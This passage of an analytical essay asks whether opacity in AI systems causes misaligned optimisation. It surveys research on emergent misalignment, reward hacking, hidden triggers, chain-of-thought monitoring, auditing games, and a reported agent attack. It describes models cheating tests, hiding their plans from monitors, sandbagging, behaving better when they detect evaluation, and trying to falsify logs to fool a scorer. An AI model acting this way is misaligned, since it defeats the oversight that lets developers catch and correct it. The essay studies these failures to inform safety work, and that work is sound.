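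They then tried to prevent the spread by first training the model on about 56,000 documents that presented such cheating as useful and acceptable. The model seemed to absorb this, since it approved of cheating when asked directly, under hostile instructions, in debate and when it judged its own attempts. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores in four runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, all higher than in any of the five runs without the documents. If the documents had no effect, all four runs would score higher than the other five by chance only once in 126 times.

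This matters for Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o because a model's stated opinion of a strategy does not reliably show how it will behave after further training. His point about scale still holds, because all these models were answering questions or acting in simulations. Betley and colleagues say their tests may not predict practical harm.

### How often narrow training spreads

Attempts to repeat the insecure-code result on open models have produced widely varying rates of misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication in which only 2 of 12 models became misaligned consistently, and another study that found rates well under 1%. By contrast, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its misaligned rate from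 0 to 40.7%.

Superficial features of the data can also affect the outcome. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure the misalignment almost immediately, but most of this apparent cure depended on differences in response length. When the lengths were matched, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models and found that their susceptibility spanned almost the full range of its measure. The two newest models were the least susceptible, but the trend with age was not consistent across the others. Betley and colleagues had found the effect strongest in their most capable models, so it is unclear whether the problem will grow or shrink as models improve. The rate for GPT-4o is therefore not a reliable estimate for other models, but the failures to replicate do not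 invalidate the controlled results where the effect did appear.

### Causing a wrong goal and concealing it

Two questions help separate the effects of opacity in these experiments from those of training: whether a readable model would have learned the same goal, and whether a developer who could read that goal would have stopped training the model.

The two-weight learner answers the first question for a simple case, because it walks away from the coin even though anyone can read its weights, 0.2 for the coin and 0.4 for direction. The networks that evolved to eat after poison and refuse after food are also readable, and they too learned the wrong rule. In both cases the training examples fit the wrong rule as well as the right one, and that ambiguity is the same whether or not anyone can read the network.

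Researchers have not compared large readable and unreadable networks on the same task, so the evidence on the first question is limited. A readable design might have different inductive biases, such as a preference for simple rules. That preference would help where the intended goal is simple and hurt where the substitute goal is simpler.

The answer to the second question depends on where the developer expects the coins to be after training. If every future level will have its coin on the right, "go right" does no harm and the developer might sensibly keep the agent. If some coins may be elsewhere, a developer who could see the goal would have good reason to change the training.

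| Experiment | Source of the divergence | What a developer who could read it might do |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin and the end of the level always coincided | Move the coin in some training levels |
| Insecure code | The examples fitted a broad lesson as well as a narrow one | Withhold the model or change the examples |
| Exploitable coding tasks | The checks rewarded cheating, and the cheating spread | Repair the checks, and test for the spread |

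Legibility could therefore prevent many misaligned systems from reaching users. It could also reduce the number that finish training with a wrong goal, if developers inspected the goal as it formed and corrected it. Opacity removes these opportunities for correction, so it contributes to the harm from a wrong goal without causing the goal itself. Thorstad likewise lists the difficulty of detecting a wrong goal separately from the ways one can arise.

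Researchers can discover a network's goal from its behaviour, without reading the goal inside the network. Langosco and colleagues found the CoinRun fault by moving the coin, and Betley and colleagues found the fault in their models by asking eight questions. In the exploitable coding tasks, anyone who looked at the programs could see the cheating. Behavioural tests work when somebody thinks of the right situation to try.

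Testers are much less likely to find the behaviour if it has a trigger. *Emergent Misalignment*, the first paper on the insecure-code result, describes models that became misaligned only when a particular trigger was present, which hid the fault from anyone who did not know the trigger. If the trigger is one word out of 50,000, testers who try 1,000 different words have a 2% chance of finding it.

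Reading the training data may not help either. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers, and training on them could make another model misaligned, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. When the tests and the data both show nothing wrong, the remaining place to look is inside the model, where researchers have begun to audit for hidden goals.

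The opacity claim may still hold in a narrower form, in which a learned goal that nobody chose must be opaque to remain undetected by developers who are looking for it. The developers have to be looking, because Murphy could have read the faulty lines in his game-playing program at any time and still took about six weekends to notice them. This narrower claim covers only detection, since a developer could read the goal and deploy the system anyway, and the system would then be misaligned but no longer opaque.

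## Opaque systems that have stayed mostly harmless

The neural route planner showed that opacity alone is not enough to cause misaligned optimisation, but it is an easy case because the council can check every answer it gives. Other people are the most familiar example of opaque systems that we rely on but cannot check in full.

### How well people know their own reasons

Nobody can tell why a person made a decision by looking at their brain cells, so we usually ask them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected evidence that the answers are often wrong. In one experiment, presented as a consumer survey, 52 shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings that were actually identical. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position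 had made a difference, almost everyone said no. A larger study, with 378 people and four different nightgowns, also found that people favoured the right-hand end without mentioning it.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which hinted at the answer to a later question. Students who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, were more likely to say Tide when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such hints, the share of students who gave the expected word rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all of them could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason, saying instead that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it.

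People also reported influences that did not exist. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions described the baby's messy crib. This description made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract, yet 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour with common-sense theories of cause and effect, which an outsider can apply just as well.

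These experiments do not show how often people misreport their reasons in everyday life, because the researchers chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Some of the errors they discuss have serious consequences, however. Latané and Darley had earlier found that people were less likely to help a stranger in distress when others were present, and that they denied this influence no matter how they were asked about it.

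In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed the swap at once in only 46 of 354 such trials, or 13%. Even counting every later sign of suspicion, they noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. Their reasons for the swapped faces were as confident and detailed as their reasons for real choices, and some cited features that only the swapped face had.

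People who say nothing may still have noticed. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran a computer version of the card trick in which 41 people each saw eight swapped photographs. They objected aloud to 56.4% of the swaps. The researchers then explained the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs, which brought the total detected to 92.1%. Their pupils also widened, a sign of surprise, at many of the swaps they didn't object to. This version had more swaps and gave people plenty of time to look, so it probably made noticing easier than the card trick did. But of the ten people who never objected, eight said they had made up reasons for the picture in front of them, so a listener would have got a false account whether or not they had noticed the swap.

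Other evidence is more favourable to human self-knowledge. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, compared people's accounts of how they had weighed up several options with the process that a computer model inferred from their choices. Accuracy varied a lot, but over five studies it was often high, and higher than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misread the stocking experiment, because not knowing what caused a decision process is different from not knowing the process itself. That distinction may support the philosophical case for introspection, but an unnoticed cause matters as much as an unnoticed process when predicting what a person will do next.

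### What makes human opacity tolerable

People are opaque to each other mostly in how their brains work. They can guess each other's goals fairly well because they have similar brains, bodies and needs, so an observer can ask what she would want in the same position. A person's power is also limited. A dishonest clerk can cheat only the customers he deals with, and he can't work around the clock. Courts judge him by what he did and don't need to know how his brain produced it, and a bad reputation may keep him from getting another job. People have also watched each other for thousands of years, and an employer can ask how a candidate behaved in earlier jobs.

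Even a doubtful explanation is useful if it constrains the later decisions of the person who gives it. A manager who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience will face criticism if she then hires somebody with less. This gives her a reason to make her later decisions fit the explanation, whatever caused the first one.

These restraints fail often enough that human minds can't be called harmless. People commit fraud, and rulers whom no court could check have killed millions. The human record shows that people can live with opacity when other things limit the damage, but most of those things do not automatically carry over to AI. A language model has learned from human writing but does not share human biology. Millions of people can use copies of it at once, and the threat of prison does not restrain it. Developers can deliberately rebuild some of the restraints, for example by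 limiting what an AI agent can access.

### The double-standard dispute

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) use evidence of this kind to defend opaque AI in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They argue that human decisions also have serious transparency problems, and that in some respects AI is only a little worse, or even better. They think people who demand full explanations from software probably overestimate how much explanation they get from a judge or a doctor.

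The best-developed reply is from Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, who grants for the sake of argument that AI is as transparent as people are, but objects that the two kinds of opacity hide different things. The hidden workings of a human decision-maker's mind will not lead her to turn the universe into paper clips, as a machine does in a well-known thought experiment about following an instruction with no regard for anything else. Nobody has the same assurance about opaque AI. A more everyday worry is that human prejudice takes familiar forms, while software may discriminate, and conceal it, in new ways. If such a system also gave plausible reasons for its decisions, as people do, the discrimination would be harder to spot.

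Hill concludes that the right standard of transparency depends on how stable, uniform and safe the hidden processes are, and that human processes are better in all three respects. The claim about uniformity is debatable. All copies of one version of a language model have the same weights, so they are more alike than any two people, and together they hold more conversations in a week than a person could in many lifetimes. However, they also share any faults. Hill's argument about stability is stronger, because developers often replace a version within months, and what people have learned about the old one may not apply to the new one. ChatGPT's users found this when an update made it flatter them.

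The force of Hill's objection depends on what a system can do. Software that sorts X-rays can do nothing else, and an auditor can compare its output with later diagnoses, so it seems fair to hold it to no higher standard than a radiologist. An agent that writes and runs its own programs can go wrong in more ways than anyone can list. Günther and Kasirzadeh are similarly selective in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defending a higher standard for algorithms in two kinds of situation.

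### Medicines and AlphaFold

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London defends opaque systems by comparing them with medicines. Doctors gave aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism remains uncertain. They use these drugs because there is good evidence that they help. London adds that plausible theories about mechanisms have often misled doctors. He argues that where knowledge of causes is patchy, an accurate system that nobody can explain may be better than a less accurate one that people can explain, provided doctors use it only for tasks it has been tested on.

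A trial of heart drugs illustrates his point about theories. Certain irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress them, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which reported its full results in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. The doctors knew what the drugs did to the heartbeat, but a regular heartbeat was only a proxy for survival.

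Trials are more reliable for tablets than for language models. Every tablet of a drug contains the same molecule, which acts the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial. Trials still miss some rare side effects and some harms that take years to appear, so regulators keep collecting reports after a drug goes on sale.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, fits London's argument well. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and measuring that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts the positions of the atoms from the sequence of amino acids. Nobody can state the full set of rules its network uses to do this, but biologists can check the results. In 2020 AlphaFold entered a contest called CASP, in which entrants predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its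 typical error was about the width of an atom. It also gives each part of a prediction a confidence score, so biologists know where to be careful.

AlphaFold is clear evidence that an opaque network can be accurate and useful. It is weaker evidence about misaligned optimisation, because it only predicts protein structures and doesn't choose actions in the world. A wrong prediction does harm only if somebody relies on it without checking.

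### The safety record of language models

Language models are a harder test, since they take questions on any subject and many now act as agents. At least 700 million people use the leading AI systems every week, according to the February 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. If opacity alone reliably led to severe misalignment, use on this scale should have made that obvious.

The report found that AI systems in real use did not consistently show the abilities that loss of control would require, such as evading oversight. In laboratories they showed simple versions of these abilities, but usually failed in basic ways or got caught. For example, when researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. Other models scored unusually low on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores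 would lead to restrictions.

Chatbots have also failed in ordinary use. An early version of one leading chatbot threatened to blackmail and hack a user, and OpenAI released and then withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. Even faults that are mild for most people can seriously affect a few. About 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 490,000 people, show signs of an acute mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania. Some research suggests that chatbots can amplify delusions in already vulnerable people, although there is no clear evidence that they cause mental illness.

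In July 2026, five months after the report appeared, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, without permission. Although this did not happen in ordinary use, it suggests that "mostly harmless" describes chatbots in conversation better than agents with tools.

A system can also have a good record for reasons other than good goals. According to the report, loss of control requires a system that is able to undermine human control, tends to do so, and works in a setting that gives it the opportunity. If any of these conditions is missing, humans keep control. A model with a bad tendency but little ability would look as safe as one without the tendency, until a more capable version inherited it.

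Laboratory experiments also do not settle how models will behave in real use. Uuk and colleagues rated 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025 on whether they measured what they were meant to, covered it fully, and would carry over to real conditions. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports it but has serious weaknesses, not that it is improbable. No study got a high rating for carrying over to real conditions, which weakens the reassuring results as well as the alarming ones.

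### How little a clean record proves

Suppose that a system has gone through $n$ independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a record is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians ask how high $p$ would have to be for a clean record to be surprising, and the usual convention is a chance of 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\quad\text{so}\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

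After $n$ trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$, a result known as the rule of three. After 10,000 clean trials the bound is 0.0003, which allows up to 300 failures in a million uses. If 700 million people each used the system once a week, that could mean 210,000 failures a week. The true rate may be zero, but the trials alone cannot establish that. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million clean trials.

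The rule also gives every failure equal weight, although one failure by an agent that runs a power grid could do more damage than 300 rude replies. It is valid only if the trials are independent and typical of real use, and testers notice every failure. If any of these conditions isn't met, 10,000 clean trials are weaker evidence of a low failure rate than the rule implies.

| What the 10,000 clean trials were like | Trials they are worth | Failures they allow per million uses |
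|---|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 10,000 | 300 |
| Testers notice only one failure in ten | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Testers reworded each of 100 situations 100 times, and the system treats all versions of a situation alike | 100 | 30,000 |
| The system recognises 99% of the trials as tests and always behaves well in those | 100 | 30,000 |
| The system recognises every trial as a test and always behaves well in tests | 0 | No limit |

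Testers seldom know which row applies to them. They can count the distinct situations they have tried, but not the failures they have overlooked.

The bound also fails when conditions change. In the standard version of CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent that ignored the coin and ran to the right could collect it in 10,000 levels in a row. The rule of three would put that agent's failure rate below 0.03%, but only for levels with the coin in that position. When researchers moved the coin in the 2023 experiment, their agent missed it in about 41% of levels. Conditions change all the time for language models, because users think of new tasks and developers connect the models to new tools.

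Even a test that perfectly imitates users' tasks may not be enough if the system can use some other clue to distinguish the test from real use. The gridworld agent that crosses the forbidden tile only when no supervisor is present would pass any number of supervised trials. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, language models now distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to. During one test, the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3 model included the suggestion that the task might be a test of alignment.

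Uuk and colleagues are more doubtful about this ability, which they call situational awareness. They think the evidence leans slightly against it, because a model that answers questions about itself correctly may only be repeating memorised facts, though they add that more generous scoring could reverse the verdict. Which view is right makes little difference to the rule of three. The gridworld agent responds to a single visible cue without knowing what a supervisor is. A language model that responded to the artificial style of test questions would spoil the trials in the same way, whether or not it knew anything about itself.

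The testers had a warning about o3 because its suspicion appeared in its written reasoning. A model that responded to the same cue without writing about it could have the same clean test record as a safe model.

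## What happened when systems were made easier to read

People could read o3's suspicion because models write their reasoning in ordinary language. If opacity contributes to misaligned optimisation, making systems easier to read should change how often they go wrong, or how often people notice or fix the problem. Researchers have measured the effects of giving monitors a model's reasoning, giving auditors tools for looking inside a network, and showing people the formula behind a prediction. But no experiment seems to have taken a large set of AI systems, made half of them legible and compared how many in each half were misaligned.

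### Reading a model's chain of thought

Many language models write a chain of thought before they answer or act. A monitor, usually another language model, can read this text and flag signs of misbehaviour. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on a model they were training to write code. The model sometimes wrote that it planned to cheat on its tests, and then did so. The monitor caught much of this cheating. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) also reports that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. For example, a line of code that returns 42 may be correct or may be a trick to pass one test, but if the model has written "I'll just return what the test expects", there is little doubt that it is a trick.

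But the chain of thought does not record everything that affects an answer. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, the models often wrote false arguments for those answers, much as the shoppers gave false reasons for choosing their stockings.

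Reasoning that leaves out a hint is not always false. Exame reports that Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed for not mentioning the hint passed other measures of faithfulness. The chain of thought is therefore useful but incomplete evidence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends using it alongside other safety methods and warns that it may be fragile.

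### Training that hides the reasoning

Baker and colleagues also penalised the model in training whenever a monitor found a plan to cheat in its chain of thought. The model learned to leave such plans out, but it kept cheating, and the cheating became harder to see.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a coding model earns 1 point when its program passes the tests and loses 1 point when the monitor flags its reasoning.

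| What the model does | Passes the tests | Flagged | Average score without the penalty | Average score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly | 40% | 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Cheats and writes down the plan | 100% | 90% | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Cheats without writing down the plan | 100% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Without the penalty, both kinds of cheating score the same. The penalty makes open cheating the worst strategy, but silent cheating still scores more than twice as much as honest work. A heavier penalty may not help, because honest work scores highest only when the penalty exceeds 6 points, and that threshold rises to 60 if the model finds a way of writing that the monitor flags just 1% of the time.

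In Baker and colleagues' experiment, the model began cheating before further optimisation made the cheating opaque. Someone who saw only the finished model would find both cheating and uninformative reasoning, and might conclude that the opacity had allowed the cheating to develop. A correlation between opacity and misaligned optimisation therefore does not show which caused the other.

Developers can avoid most of this pressure by keeping the monitor's findings out of the reward. Some pressure remains if they discard every model that the monitor flags and train another, because they will eventually keep one whose reasoning merely looks clean. Developers can also apply the pressure by accident. OpenAI aims not to grade chains of thought in training, but it discovered that it had done so in some runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Its analyses showed no clear loss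 of monitorability (how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour). Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, accepts in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that this evidence rules out a huge and easily measured effect, but points out that a weaker influence on the grades could have escaped OpenAI's methods and still done serious damage.

### GPT-6 Astra

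Reasoning can also become harder to read when nobody penalises it. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that several leading models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought. It welcomed this result because such models may also be unable to disguise their reasoning. Larger models had somewhat more control, but it declined quickly with longer thinking and with more training after the initial stage.

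Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, calls the change a "substantial decrease", according to The Stack. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on capability tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text.

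Part of the explanation may be a change in the network's design. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explains that OpenAI now uses a design called a looped Transformer, which lets its models compute for longer before they produce each piece of their chain of thought. This seems to make the models more capable, but it may also leave less of their reasoning in the written chain of thought. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further until no reasoning is readable.

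A later study, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), suggests that the problem is wider than one design. It measured how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what they write. Models that were better at predicting text before any further training were also better at unwritten reasoning, and some design changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the chain of thought. Both measures are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but the researchers expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) likewise reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. So developers can produce opacity just by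 optimising for capability, without any misaligned goal.

Astra also appears to be more opaque than Sol but less misaligned. OpenAI rates it as better aligned and says it was better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour.

The number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor catches it. If Sol and Astra each misbehaved 100 times, and the monitor caught 80 of Sol's cases but only 40 of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags without behaving any better. OpenAI's other alignment tests make it less likely that missed cases explain the whole difference, but models may behave differently in tests. Exame reports that in a November study by OpenAI, six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7%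 of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the sessions examined from real use of OpenAI's coding agent. Astra is therefore suggestive evidence that a less readable model can be better aligned, but its lower readability also makes the improvement harder to confirm.

### Auditing games

Researchers can use interpretability tools to look for misalignment that a model does not write down. They test these tools with auditing games, in which one group plants a fault in a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. In a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues published in 2025, three of four teams found the hidden objective. Amodei says that several teams succeeded in an exercise of this kind at Anthropic, and that some of them used interpretability tools productively.

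Human teams are hard to assemble and cannot play the same auditing game twice, so researchers have begun to use AI auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes one that used interpretability tools to hypothesise that a model recommended bottled water too often, then set out to check. This example shows that a tool can help, but measuring how much requires testing many models and comparing auditors with and without the tool.

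Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *AuditBench*. They trained copies of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. For each behaviour, they trained some copies on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour. The models often confessed when asked, which would have made the behaviours too easy to find, so the researchers also trained them not to confess, using two methods. The combinations gave 56 models.

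The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. It could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it also had one other tool. It ended each attempt with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. It made 16 attempts on every model in each condition.

| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None, only chat | 35.5% |
| Another model writes passages for the target to continue | 58.0% |
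| Another model sets up chats in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Another model writes the opening words of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the target's internal numbers to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools in the table get the target model to produce unusual text rather than looking inside the network. One target gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback but treated everyone else normally. When it had to write the user's messages itself, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. This led the auditor to the right answer in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the target and 14 of 16 on another. No interpretability tool helped with that behaviour on either version.

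Interpretability tools helped with some of the models. Among those trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, the five tools that used the network's internals raised the auditor's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. One of these models was sceptical about regulating AI, and the auditor exposed this in only 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone. The auditor succeeded in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal numbers down into recognisable concepts, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about those numbers. But the auditor succeeded in 15 by writing the opening words of the model's replies, which required no access to the internals.

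The gains disappeared when the researchers used the stronger training against confession. On those models, auditors with interpretability tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse on average than auditors who could only chat with the models. Here too, optimisation made a system harder to read, although the researchers did it on purpose.

Tools can also reveal a clue that the auditor fails to use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results directly into its code. The sparse autoencoder picked out concepts related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable auditor might have followed the clue, so these results may understate how useful the tools are.

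### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Planted faults may be unusually easy to find because narrow training tends to leave traces. If a researcher has trained a model to keep one word secret, a tool may show that word in the network's internal numbers even when the conversation is unrelated to it. An auditor can then search for whatever seems out of place.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested interpretability tools on faults that had arisen naturally. In one of their examples, a program contains this function, written here as a formula in which $u$ is a random number from 0 up to but not including 1:

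$$\text{randomNum}(\text{max},\text{min})=\lfloor u\times\text{max}\rfloor+\text{min}$$

With a "max" of 10 and a "min" of 2, the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result between 2 and 11. Google's Gemma-3-27B gave users a range of 2 to 9. The researchers suspected that the names caused the error, so they renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic. The error fell from 26 of 30 answers to 1 of 30.

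Karvonen and colleagues automated this procedure. A language model looked for odd behaviour in tens of thousands of conversations, proposed causes and tested each one by editing the prompt. The researchers then asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether particular edits would change the behaviour. They gave it the conversation and, in some conditions, one of three interpretability tools: sparse autoencoders, activation oracles or a tool that describes a network's internal numbers in plain English.

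None of the tools improved the predictor's predictions for either of the two models studied. The tools also didn't help when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro was the predictor. They usually showed both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but seldom the connection between them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the tool that writes plain English explicitly stated a cause in only 0.6% of cases.

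The test was partly artificial, since anyone could learn the effect of an edit by making it. The predictor also could not alter the network's internals, as the researchers did when they steered the maze agent. Interpretability tools matter most when no such experiment is possible, such as when finding out whether an unwritten suspicion of being tested affected a model's behaviour. But tools that fail on questions with checkable answers deserve less trust in those cases. The experiments with edited prompts made the behaviour more predictable for one or two dollars per investigation, even though the mechanism remained opaque.

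The researchers also trained models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour, and the models improved considerably. To test whether a model had special access to its own workings, they trained two small models on data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, which suggests that neither had special access. Nisbett and Wilson had reached a similar conclusion about people.

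### People who could see the formula

All these tools show only part of how a neural network works. A simple formula can be understood completely, so researchers can use one to test whether people who can see exactly how a model works are better at catching its mistakes.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues recruited 3,800 people online to estimate the prices of flats with the help of a model. Some saw the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

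The simplest version predicted a flat's price from two facts, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a fixed amount. People who saw this formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its advice on ordinary flats no more closely than people who saw a model that used eight facts and hid its formula. Everyone would have done better on average by accepting the predictions.

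The experiments also included flats that the model priced much too high. One had a single bedroom, three bathrooms and only 350 square feet, so the formula added $1,050,000 for the bathrooms and $350,000 for the floor area. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the formula corrected the model less on flats like these than people who could not see it, even though they should have been in the best position to notice the problem.

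| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Smaller corrections |
| 2 | 750 | Prices closer to the US average | Smaller corrections |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning about unusual flats | Smaller corrections without the warning, no significant difference with it |

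In the first two experiments, the effect was clear for a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms, but not for one with two bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the flat. The third and fourth experiments fit this explanation, because an early estimate or a warning makes people look at the flat.

The participants were members of the public doing a short task for a few dollars, so the study does not show that engineers would make the same mistake. The researchers' own experience suggests otherwise. They devised the misleading flats after reading the formula and seeing that it gave extra bathrooms far too much weight, and they note that this would have been harder with a black box. Being able to read the formula helped the researchers, who were looking for a fault, but did not help, or even hindered, the participants, who were only using the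 model.

Extra information may distract AI monitors too. Exame reports a security simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's actions. It missed 19% of the records that contained a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it could also read the full chain of thought. A convincing justification might have led the monitor to excuse actions it would otherwise have flagged, but OpenAI's report on the model gives neither an explanation nor the number of records. The institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. Other researchers have found cases in which the reasoning exposed problems that the actions alone did not, so this result does not show that monitors should ignore the reasoning.

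### From noticing a fault to removing it

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that readable reasoning does not prevent harm unless somebody acts on it in time. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the attack for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be learning how an automated scorer would judge their work, so that they could trick it into passing them. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. The agents' chains of thought showed that they joined the attack partly to help the other agents. At least a fifth of the agents studied also showed interest in falsifying the records of their actions to fool the scorer, though they did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning. Investigators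 could read all this afterwards, but the attack had gone on for days.

Knowing what the agents were trying to do is also not enough to prevent a similar incident. According to The Decoder, METR called afterwards for independent investigations with two separate tasks. The first is to establish what happened, including how the agents' reasoning developed. The second is to find the root cause, for instance whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and to check whether the developer's planned remedies would address it. A chain of thought can show an agent's plan without showing which training examples made such plans more likely.

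In these studies, making systems easier to read mostly affected how well people detected problems, and sometimes made detection worse. Correcting the problems took a further step, such as repairing a test or retraining the model. OpenAI has said, according to Gizmodo, that monitoring chains of thought helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour. This is plausible, but it is the company's own account, and it does not separate the effect of reading the reasoning from that of the repairs that followed.

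There is little evidence that making a system easier to read changes its tendency towards misaligned optimisation unless the fault is also repaired. A monitor that only reads a model's reasoning does not change its weights, and when Baker and colleagues used the monitor's findings in training, the model became better at hiding its cheating. *AuditBench* cannot show how far earlier detection would reduce the number of misaligned systems, because the researchers built a fault into every model.

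## Choosing between legibility, better objectives, incentives and control

Interventions are best compared by how much risk each removes for its cost and how much it helps the others work. Even if reading a system changes little until somebody repairs it, that alone doesn't justify moving money from interpretability to repairs. A safeguard such as a smoke alarm can be worth paying for even though it doesn't remove a necessary cause of the harm.

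### How the ranking depends on the assumptions

In the invented three-route example, hidden goals (10%), known proxies (10%) and competition (5%) gave an opaque system a total risk of 0.2305. Perfect legibility removed the first route completely, but real tools would miss some goals. If they remove 70% of that route, the total risk is

$$1-(0.97\times0.90\times0.95)=0.171.$$

Suppose instead that developers choose better targets and governments restrain competition, and that this halves the other two routes. The total risk is then

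$$1-(0.90\times0.95\times0.975)=0.166.$$

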